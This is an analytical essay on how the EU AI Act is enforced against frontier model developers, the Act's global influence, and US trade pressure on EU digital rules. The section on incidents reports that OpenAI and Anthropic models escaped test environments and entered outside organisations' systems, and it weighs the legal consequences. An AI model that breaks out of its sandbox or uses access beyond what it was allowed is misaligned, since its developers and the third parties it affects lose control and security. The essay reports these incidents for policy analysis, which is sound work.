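A developer can challenge a Commission decision before the EU's General Court and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. Article 101 lets the judges cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, so a model the Commission had ordered off the market would stay off unless the developer won a separate court order.

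EU judges decide for themselves what a law means, but they usually give the Commission some latitude on complex technical assessments. A developer would therefore have a better chance of winning an argument about whether the Act applies than one about how dangerous its model is.

### The Scientific Panel and the Office's staff

The Commission appointed the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, in June 2026. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and its members include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Most members work in academia, according to the Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of members can send the AI Office a qualified alert about a model, which allows the Commission to use all its powers over the developer. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to send a developer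 a request for information, though the Office may refuse.

Each EU country must have at least one and at most three members on the 60-seat panel. This gives every government some stake in the panel, but it commits 27 seats before anyone has compared the candidates' knowledge of frontier models.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping their developers' control. Its members warned of weak security and safety practices at leading laboratories and suspected that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Neither the Commission nor Euronews described the warning as a qualified alert.

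*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026. The regulation and compliance team had 34 and the AI safety team 38. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to these two teams, the teams would have 110 people in total. A Pour Demain report cited by Christoph recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

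Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. She expects the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. That focus makes sense for a team this small, though the Office has also spent some of its time chasing missing summaries of training data. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to help test models.

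Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament and one of the Act's main architects, told AFP that the Office needs political support and operational autonomy as well as staff. Because the Office is not an independent agency and the Commission also handles the EU's trade relations with Washington, an official with a strong case against an American developer may still have to wait until the commissioners decide the time is right.

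### The requests since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. There is some reason to prefer Mätzler's date, since his firm represents model providers in the EU and dealt with the Office on their behalf. The dates could both be right if the Office sent the requests in batches.

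One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission has not published the list of recipients. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

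The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. The Office asked them to provide the summary and explain how they comply with EU copyright law.

Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". For the AI systems that the Office supervises, a simple request does not require a reply, though a false answer can lead to a fine. But Mondaq describes requests to model developers as legally binding. A developer that ignored one because of its title would be taking a considerable risk.

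The requests that drew the most attention concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026 both companies disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 tests and found that three versions of its model Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. It blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, that had left the models connected to the internet. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, officials said in Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice*.

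Bloomberg reported that the Commission wrote to the two companies in October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, the AI Office had by then judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient. But AFP already listed both companies as recipients of requests in early October, and the subjects Virkkunen listed in a speech on 14 October were those of the August security requests. KultureGeek (2026) reports two requests to each company. The most likely sequence is a general request in August and a second in October about the incidents.

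The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. It received the replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

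Proceedings in December or January would come four or five months after the Commission gained its powers. Christoph notes that the Commission moved at a similar pace under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It opened a case against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but issued no fines in the first year.

### Does the Act reach a model that is still in testing?

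Lawyers who doubt that the Commission can act over these incidents rely on an exemption in Article 2(8) of the Act. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its provider places it on the market.
2. The incidents happened while the companies were testing models that they had not yet placed on the EU market.
3. A model that gets out of a test has not reached the market by doing so.
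4. So the Act did not apply to the incidents.

Nobody disputes that the exemption exists, but it has an exception for "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory in order to gather data. That does not describe the models loose on the internet, because neither company meant them to be where they ended up.

Article 55 gives the Commission better support, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks includes those that stem from a model's "development". That word would seem to add very little if all testing were exempt. Bloomberg's sources follow this reasoning when they describe the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. A defence lawyer could answer that the word covers risks that begin in development but cause harm only after release, such as those from tampered training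 data, and does not cover a test that goes wrong.

The text allows either reading. The Commission took its position before the incidents, in non-binding 2025 guidelines under which the duties start with the main training run.

The claim that the models were not yet on the market is the weakest part of the lawyers' argument, at least for OpenAI. The Next Web reported that one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident was Sol, OpenAI's flagship, and a flagship is normally on sale. The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when the provider places the model on the market, so it did not cover further tests of Sol if Sol was on the EU market at the time. OpenAI might say that it was testing a different version, but that would be hard to defend because the Commission treats a model that its original developer has trained further as the same model.

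Anthropic is in a stronger position. It had released one of its models, Mythos 5, to a limited number of partners. It is unclear whether any were in the EU, given the American restrictions on the Mythos line. If none were, Anthropic could argue that the model never reached the EU market.

The Commission's public statements have mostly concerned what happens after a model escapes. An unnamed official told Euronews that it "won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model gets out and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example, because it operates worldwide and the incident affected customers in the EU. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told AFP much the same, but referred to any loss of control with consequences for the EU market. The difference in wording could matter because Anthropic maintains that Claude neither escaped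 nor deliberately tried to, so Claude's case might fall under a rule about loss of control but not one about escapes.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer has put into service. His objection is persuasive, because under the Act a company places a model on the market by supplying it to others. A car maker whose prototype leaves the test track and hits somebody has not put the car on sale, although it may well be liable under other laws.

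If, as the Commission reads it, the Act begins to apply only when a model escapes, the developer had no duty under it to prevent the escape. The Commission needs that duty to have existed before the test began, and Article 55 is a better basis for it than the later effects on the market.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, also believe the Act does not cover research, development and testing. They call this a loophole and want to close it. Benifei's view carries some weight because he helped write the law, but he also wants new legislation, which gives him a reason to describe the gap as wide. The Commission has the opposite incentive because Regnier has assured Europeans that they can feel safe because of the existing rules.

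Even if the Act did apply, a fine for the events of July alone would be easy to challenge in court. Both companies had disclosed the incidents before 2 August 2026, when the power to fine began, and EU law forbids a penalty heavier than the one in force when the conduct took place. But the duties were already in force, so if either company's risk assessment for a model on the EU market was still inadequate after 2 August, the Commission could fine it for that continuing failure. The Commission has asked how the companies have changed their assessments since the incidents, which is the right question for such a case.

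The Commission's best case is therefore against OpenAI. It concerns the quality of the risk assessment for a model already on sale, and the break-in would serve as evidence. The case against Anthropic depends more on facts that are not public, such as which of its models were available in the EU and when.

If either case ends in binding commitments, the company could improve its test environments within months instead of spending years in court. But no judge would have ruled on Article 2(8), so the next developer whose model got out of a test could make the same argument.

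## Whether European rules shape conduct outside Europe

The AI Office can pursue developers only over models that reach the EU market in some way. European rules would matter far more if they also changed the models that the same developers sell outside Europe. EU laws on chemicals and personal data have influenced products and practices abroad in this way. When the Council adopted the AI Act, it said the law could also set a global standard (Crum 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism*).

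### Legal reach, market pressure and imitation

The AI Act binds foreign developers that offer models in the EU. Lawyers call this extraterritorial reach. The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond that legal duty. The effect is de facto when companies voluntarily apply the rules to products they sell elsewhere, and de jure when other governments write similar rules into law.

If OpenAI tests a model for dangerous abilities because Article 55 requires it for sales in France, that is an example of legal reach. If OpenAI then sells the tested model in Brazil because a separate untested one would cost more, the effect is de facto. If Brazil passes a law requiring the test, the effect is de jure.

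Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels Effect." Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the EU was the only jurisdiction that could set rules for the world on its own across many areas of law. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) distinguishes this power from sanctions and treaties. Foreign firms would often prefer a laxer rule, but they adopt the European one because losing the market would cost them more. They may then lobby their own governments to impose the rule on domestic competitors, which turns a de facto effect into a de jure one.

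Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung made the first full application of the theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They use "Brussels effect" more broadly, for any spread of rules from the EU, including by imitation and negotiation. They found the lobbying route documented for only one EU measure, an environmental management scheme.

The GDPR is the usual precedent for European rules shaping conduct abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58 per cent of popular websites gave American users two rights that the GDPR guarantees to Europeans, to erase their data and to take it elsewhere. Governments also had a strong reason to copy the GDPR, because similar rules helped keep data flowing freely to and from the EU. Copying the AI Act would bring no comparable benefit, because it would not give a country's developers easier access to the European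 market.

### Bradford's five conditions applied to frontier models

Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, lists five conditions that must all hold for a jurisdiction's rules to shape conduct abroad. The jurisdiction needs a large consumer market, the capacity to regulate it and the political will to make strict rules. The rules must apply to targets that cannot move to another jurisdiction, and to products that are costly to vary by region.

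Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU accounts for at least 15 per cent of the world AI market. They based that minimum on the EU's share of world output, while estimates based on AI spending and software sales gave 20 and 22 per cent. These figures are several years old, the spending estimate includes some countries outside the EU, and none of them measures sales of frontier models. Even so, they suggest that a company leaving the EU would lose access to a large part of the world market, about a fifth.

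But unlike most software, which costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, a frontier model needs chip time for every answer, and that time can't also be used to serve someone else. If a developer is short of chips and has unserved customers elsewhere, it can leave the EU and sell the same capacity to them, losing only the difference between what the two groups would pay. The EU market therefore gives the EU less influence over frontier developers than its size suggests, at least while chips are scarce.

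**Regulatory capacity.** The Commission has strong powers over model developers but only a few dozen people to use them. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that without enforcement, firms could ignore a rule even inside the EU, so it would not change their conduct elsewhere. They cite the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which reported in 2021 that 98 per cent of the major GDPR cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. The GDPR still spread beyond the EU, so slow enforcement does not necessarily stop a rule from spreading.

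To shape conduct outside Europe, an EU rule has to be stricter than others in at least some respect. The Act is strict on copyright and on documentation for the regulator. On safety, the Code of Practice lets each company choose its own limits, so a developer with a demanding internal policy may have to change very little. Crum describes the Act as largely procedural and open-ended. He expects it to become one of several approaches, with regulators watching each other's results and borrowing what works, which political scientists call experimentalist governance. He wrote before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, and a few firm decisions by the Commission could make the rules more definite.

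Developers cannot avoid the AI Act's duties by moving their laboratories, because those duties depend on where they sell a model. Their European customers will not emigrate to use a better one either, whereas investors can move their money out of a country that regulates finance strictly. Developers can, however, sell in Europe later or not at all. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022 that some would release products in other markets first.

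**Products that are costly to split.** Splitting is sometimes legally impossible. Two global companies cannot merge everywhere except in Europe, so a European veto stops the whole merger. For AI, Siegmann and Anderljung consider how early in development the European version would have to diverge. An early difference, such as in the choice of training data, means the developer has to pay for a second training run, while a late one may only require changing a setting. Tesla complied with new rules on driver assistance in 2018 by using a software update to reduce Autopilot's functions in Europe, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

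Siegmann and Anderljung wrote about the Commission's 2021 draft, which had no duties for general-purpose models. Their reasoning leads to different conclusions about different duties when applied to the final Act.

| Duty in the final Act | Cost of confining it to the EU | Likely effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting authors' reservations in training data | Very high: a second training run | The same model reaches every market |
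| Evaluating the model | High: a separate model to test | Customers everywhere get a tested model |
| Protecting the parameters from theft | High: separate storage and servers | Protection covers the model everywhere |
| Safeguards that block some requests | Low: a filter that depends on location | Possibly none |
| Public summary of training content | None, but no way to limit its readers | Anyone can read it |
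| Documents and incident reports for the AI Office | Very low: a confidential filing | Little or none |

Testing and security are therefore the safety duties most likely to spread. How developers would respond to a bad test result is less certain. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that a company that finds a fault in its European product may have to fix it in America too, because an American court could hold that the company had good reason to know of the problem. They acknowledge that this legal risk might instead lead a company to separate its products and its risk teams, so that a European finding would not apply elsewhere.

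### One standard, a separate version or no European sales

A developer facing a new EU rule can apply it everywhere, make a separate version for the EU or leave. Let M be its yearly profit from EU customers before the cost of compliance, and F the fixed cost of complying at all. Let X be the cost of applying the rule outside the EU, including sales lost to less restricted rivals, and D the cost of running two versions. Compared with leaving, which brings zero, the options are worth:

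- one global standard: M − F − X
- a separate EU version: M − F − D

M − F appears in both lines, so the choice between them depends only on whether X is smaller than D. The size of the European market determines whether the developer stays, but does not by itself make the developer apply European rules elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung's fuller version also includes the costs of identifying which customers are in the EU and preparing separate paperwork for other regulators.

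The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

| Case | M | F | X | D | One standard | Separate version | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer, duty to test the model | 800 | 60 | 5 | 150 | **735** | 590 | 0 |
| Large developer, limit on a popular feature | 800 | 60 | 400 | 20 | 340 | **720** | 0 |
| Small developer, duty to test the model | 40 | 60 | 5 | 150 | −25 | −170 | **0** |

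The large developer tests its model for all its customers because extending the tests costs 5, while a second model would cost 150. It restricts the feature only in Europe because a regional switch costs 20, while restricting the feature everywhere would drive away its other customers. The small developer stops selling in Europe in response to the same testing rule that the large developer follows worldwide.

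Scarce chips make the EU less valuable to the large developer. If the computing power that serves its European customers could earn 700 from customers elsewhere, the EU is worth only 100 to it. Using one standard for the testing duty then gives it a net gain of 35, so another 40 in fixed costs would make it leave.

Bradford notes that some firms also keep one standard to protect their reputation, since a lower standard elsewhere could suggest to customers outside Europe that their interests matter less. This raises D in the comparison, because a separate version would lose the firm goodwill as well as cost it money.

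### What developers have done

Several leading developers apply one safety policy worldwide, as the theory predicts, but they adopted those policies before the EU required them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turned an existing practice among developers into a European requirement.

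The Code may still have changed how firmly companies hold to these policies. A company that relies on the Code has to explain a weakened policy to the AI Office, which it would not have to do if the policy were voluntary. xAI published a new version of its risk framework in August 2025, the month the EU's duties began. The timing is consistent with European influence, but xAI had also made the Seoul promise. The reports that would settle the matter are confidential.

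Delayed and withheld releases are easier to observe. Google opened its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries in May 2023 and to the EU two months later, after Ireland's data-protection regulator raised questions. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 but kept it out of the EU, the UK and Switzerland until the end of February 2025. Apple held its AI features back from European iPhones until spring 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms.

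The AI Act's duties for models began only in August 2025, so they cannot have delayed any of these products. OpenAI also kept Sora out of the UK and Switzerland, which have no equivalent of the Act. Companies were mostly reacting, or said they were reacting, to the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, though a company that is short of capacity or behind schedule has a motive to blame regulators.

Google, OpenAI and Apple came to Europe within months, which suggests that the market is too valuable to abandon but not valuable enough to be served first. By contrast, since 2024 Meta's licences for Llama models that handle images have not granted rights to people and companies based in the EU, and Meta has complained of an unpredictable regulatory environment. Meta gives these models away, so M is close to zero and the company has little to lose by staying out.

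These cases weaken the claim that European rules automatically become global rules, because a product that arrives late or without some features in one region is not the same product everywhere. In 2022, Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, by Alex Engler, forecast a limited Brussels effect. According to Crum, Engler expected companies to vary greatly in their ability to separate their European operations from the rest.

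### Laws in other places

Siegmann and Anderljung warn that it is hard to tell whether a government copied the EU or responded to the same problem. Two legislatures worried about dangerous models may both require testing without having read each other's laws. A shared arbitrary detail is better evidence of copying, because two legislatures are unlikely to choose the same one by chance. The EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP is one such detail.

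California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the same number as President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The law grew out of a report that Newsom commissioned from experts after he vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. It goes further than the EU in requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the EU's maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. SB 53 seems to resemble the EU's Code mainly because both drew on the companies' own frameworks.

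Another California law, AB 2013, is more likely to have been influenced by Europe. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, much as Article 53 of the AI Act does, and Newsom signed it a few months after the EU adopted the Act. But in 2018 California passed a law requiring some bots to disclose that they are not human, three years before the Commission proposed a similar duty.

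New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she said that it built on California's framework, and she obtained amendments that brought the two closer together. They still differ on incident reporting, for which New York gives developers 72 hours and California allows 15 days. Overall, New York appears to have copied California, with little sign of EU influence.

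Illinois regulates employers that use AI, so its law is closer to the EU's rules for high-risk systems than to those for models. A 2024 amendment to its Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers about their use of AI. The state's first law in this area, on AI analysis of video interviews, took effect in 2020, before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which suggests that Illinois's approach did not originate in Europe.

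The strongest evidence that other countries copy EU rules is South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, though it seems to have adopted the EU's categories without most of its penalties. Its "high-impact" AI category resembles the EU's high-risk class, and larger foreign companies must appoint a local representative. But the government set the compute threshold for safety duties at 10^26 FLOP, higher than the EU's, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

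Governments may also be copying European rules less because many now want AI industries of their own. Mok observes in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* that countries want models trained on their own languages and cultures, and rules that keep data within their borders. These data rules could weaken the de facto effect as well. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a company that must already run separate systems for separate countries saves less by following one standard.

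Almada and Radu, in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, expect the AI Act to have some Brussels effect but argue that it would undermine the EU's ambition to spread its values. The Act follows the model of product-safety law, which they consider too narrow for protecting fundamental rights, so a government could copy it and still do little to protect those rights. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, warns that the EU's recent turn towards deregulation could also damage its credibility as a model for other countries.

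### Chinese developers and downloadable models

In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect on China unlikely because the dominant Chinese technology companies mostly operated at home, and those that went abroad tended to have separate products already, as ByteDance did with TikTok. The situation has changed because some of the best Chinese models are now open-weight, so Europeans can run them without dealing with the developer.

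In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to The Next Web, developers ranked it above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 on a blind coding leaderboard. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V3, K3 would need only about 4 per cent of its parameters, or 113 billion, active for each token to cross the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In V3 the share was 5.5 per cent. K3 is probably a systemic-risk model, but this estimate assumes that its token count and active share are similar to V3's.

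On paper, Moonshot has the same duties as OpenAI, and the AI Office would find parts of its job easier with Moonshot. The Office needs no permission to test a Moonshot model that it can download, whereas it waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos.

The EU can penalize Chinese companies with large European businesses. Ireland's data-protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, and ByteDance and Alibaba both have European sales and assets to lose. A developer such as DeepSeek or Moonshot has few, and a Chinese court is very unlikely to collect a fine for the Commission. A company could therefore supply the European market and ignore the rule, an option the earlier comparison left out. That option is worth M minus whatever the EU can collect. For a developer that gives its model away and owns nothing in Europe, both amounts are close to zero, and compliance would only cost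 money.

Italy has already had difficulty enforcing the GDPR against a foreign AI company. In January 2025 its data-protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled Italians' data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Italians could still download the model's parameters, and companies elsewhere in Europe went on hosting copies that DeepSeek did not control.

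European authorities have more power over intermediaries such as app stores and cloud providers. The AI Act makes limited use of this power for models, because Article 93 directs the Commission's orders to developers, not to the sites that host copies. Even so, a large host might remove an open-weight model if the Commission ordered its developer to withdraw it.

The EU can also apply its rules to European firms that build on a Chinese model. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its model's distribution and use, a firm that puts the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider. The firm then takes on the provider's duties, though it often knows little about how the developer trained the model. If the developer instead allows European use and ignores the Act, the duties stay with the developer, which the Commission cannot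 punish.

Commercial pressure may achieve more than fines. Siegmann and Anderljung expected firms that build high-risk products to ask model developers for documentation, because it is hard to build a compliant product on an undocumented model. A European bank or hospital supplier could require documentation by contract, and a Chinese developer that wanted to sell it support or hosting would have a reason to agree. Because the high-risk duties are postponed to December 2027, that pressure will come later, and a firm that only downloads the model's parameters has no contract in which to ask for documentation.

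Chinese rules can also have effects in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that Chinese exports might spread Beijing's standards, and a downloaded model keeps the behaviour its developer trained into it, including any tendency to avoid subjects that Beijing censors. Users can undo some of this. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on censored subjects. A European firm could do the same, but it would still lack the developer's records of how the model was trained and tested.

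## Whether the rules can withstand pressure to loosen them

Foreign developers have little reason to follow European rules that they expect the EU to drop. Regulatory autonomy includes the ability to keep and enforce rules under outside pressure, as well as to pass them. Canada, for example, had enacted a tax on the digital revenue of large online companies but cancelled it in June 2025, within days of President Trump breaking off trade talks over it.

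A government can also lose autonomy without repealing a rule. It can postpone the rule, narrow it, or leave it in force but stop opening cases. Repeal and postponement are public, but when officials drop a case, outsiders can rarely tell whether they did so under pressure or for lack of evidence. This matters for the AI Act's rules on models because only the Commission enforces them and most of the leading developers are American.

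### American tariffs and threats

Washington began complaining before the duties on models took effect. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In April the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice. But Washington objected mainly to other laws, above all the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and national taxes on digital services.

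The EU and the United States reached a trade truce at Turnberry in Scotland in July 2025. The EU accepted a 15 per cent American tariff on most of its goods and promised not to introduce network usage fees, which telecoms companies would charge large online services for carrying their traffic. The Commission maintained that its digital laws were not part of the deal.

The threats continued after the truce. In August 2025 Trump said he would impose tariffs and restrict chip exports to countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. The chip threat matters for AI because European data centres mostly run on American chips. In December the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The US Trade Representative then named European companies that might face fees or restrictions in the United States, including Mistral. The State Department also barred Thierry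 Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the Digital Services Act, from entering the country.

The Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, and his administration turned to other trade laws. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows tariffs after an investigation finds that a foreign practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that members of Congress wanted such an investigation of the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act.

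Two days later, on 23 July, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for favouring its own services in search results and restricting what app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Trump announced a Section 301 investigation the next day. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* quotes his promise that the fines on American technology companies "will be entirely reversed". According to 冯 (2026), in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer complained that fines on Google alone exceeded 2 per cent of the EU's budget. France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, made that complaint more plausible by describing a Google fine of roughly $5 billion as "a new revenue stream" for the EU budget.

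Trump had said the investigation would begin immediately, but Greer's office had still not started the formal procedure later that summer, according to Insider.gr's *Η νέα στρατηγική των Βρυξελλών απέναντι στις απειλές για δασμούς*, which summarises reporting by Politico. On 28 November, Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging the president to open the investigation. That opinion column, the source of the Haddad quotation, is hostile to the EU's rules.

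Tariffs on other grounds were moving faster. On 25 November Greer's office proposed a 15 per cent tariff on EU goods because of excess manufacturing capacity, as National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) explains. The rate would rise to 20 per cent if Washington judged talks or the EU's existing commitments unsatisfactory. The proposal does not concern digital law, but an administration that regards European fines as a breach of the truce could impose the higher rate in response.

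The EU sells more than €500 billion of goods a year to the United States, so the extra five percentage points of tariff would cost up to €25 billion a year if trade did not change and there were no exemptions. European exporters and American importers would share that cost. The largest fine the Commission could impose on OpenAI is probably less than a tenth of that amount. Carmakers and machine builders would bear much of the cost of a dispute about AI safety, which gives their governments a reason to ask the Commission for restraint.

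### What the EU conceded and what it kept

The clearest concession was on tariffs. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted on removing duties on American industrial goods, and the legislation passed that month, carrying out a promise made at Turnberry. According to South China Morning Post's *EU bows to Trump pressure on tariffs but warns of future chaos* (2026), Trump had threatened "much higher" levies if the duties remained on 4 July.

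The Commission then tried to buy time through dialogue, Bernd Lange, who chairs the Parliament's trade committee, told Politico. According to Insider.gr, many Europeans expected the November midterm elections to weaken Trump, and courts had already blocked some of his tariffs. The approach seems to have worked, at least for the digital investigation.

The EU's record on sustainability law is mixed. Washington demanded that the EU protect American companies from two laws on supply chains and corporate reporting. Dnews' *Οι ΗΠΑ απειλούν την ΕΕ για τους «πράσινους» κανόνες της* reports that Brussels refused, and that a Commission spokesperson said neither its rules nor its regulatory autonomy was up for negotiation. But the EU had already cut back both laws in its own effort to reduce red tape, so American companies still got part of what they wanted.

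Digital taxes show how much European firmness depends on events in Washington, so the EU's renewed interest in them is weak evidence of autonomy. The Commission left a digital levy out of its budget plan in July 2025. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. By late November the European Council's president, António Costa, had included a levy on companies with a global turnover above €750 million in his own budget proposal. Chapman's *'Tide is turning'* reports that diplomats told Politico many countries feared a clash less after the Republicans' defeat in the midterms. Ireland and Malta still opposed the levy.

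The EU did not amend the Digital Markets Act or the Digital Services Act in response to the threats, and it fined Google while they were being made. But the fine was less than 3 per cent of the maximum the Digital Markets Act allows, which is 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, or more than €30 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet. The low amount might reflect the seriousness of the breach, but it could also reflect caution.

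There is some direct evidence that the Commission has been cautious. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale* cites a Financial Times report that tariff threats had influenced the Commission's handling of American technology cases for 18 months. One official said the Commission avoids needless provocation over technology. Anthony Whelan, its most senior competition official, denied that geopolitical pressure keeps it from opening investigations. Both accounts could be true if the pressure affects the timing of cases and the size of fines but not the number of cases.

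American pressure did not change any of the AI Act's duties on model developers. The Commission endorsed the Code of Practice despite the American letter and received its enforcement powers on schedule. After Trump's July threat, it still sent its first requests for information to model developers in late August and asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents in October. The changes to the Act mainly concern products built with AI, and European companies had campaigned for them.

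### The AI Omnibus

In July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Mistral and Airbus, asked the Commission for a two-year pause of the AI Act, covering the duties on both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Thomas Regnier, the Commission spokesperson, replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. Four months later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties but not the duties on models, which had already begun.

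The final regulation, adopted in July 2026, gives late preparation as the reason. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to meet the high-risk duties, and some countries had not set up their supervisory authorities. Without standards, a firm selling recruitment software would have to work out for itself what level of accuracy or human oversight the law required. The explanation is credible, though the Commission could have written interim specifications, which the Act allows when standards are late.

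| Provision | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
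| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

For some products, the postponement amounts to an exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version indefinitely. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users have until August 2030 to comply.

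The Omnibus also loosened some duties permanently. Companies now only have to support the learning of staff who work with AI, not ensure that they understand it sufficiently. A narrower definition of "safety component" removes some AI features from the high-risk class, such as those that only improve performance or convenience. Machinery moves almost entirely to its own safety law, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028.

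The Omnibus made the law stricter in other respects. Besides the new ban, it lets the AI Office impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on companies that obstruct its inspections or ignore its decisions. The penalties apply to the AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a developer's own chatbot, but not to the underlying models.

The main change for models in the European Union's text is procedural. The Commission can no longer use an implementing act to approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. It can still judge a code adequate, and companies can still rely on that code to show compliance.

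American and European influence on the Omnibus is hard to separate because both pushed the same way. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Brussels had been discussing adjustments to the Act with Washington. But if American pressure had been decisive, the Omnibus would probably have dropped the duties on models, which apply mostly to American companies. Instead, it relieved manufacturers and software firms, many of them European, which suggests that the European campaign mattered more.

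### Whether regulation causes Europe's lag

The campaign for delay rested largely on the claim that Europe trails in AI because of regulation. That claim holds only if Europe fell behind after the rules were introduced, complying with them is expensive, and competitors elsewhere avoid such costs.

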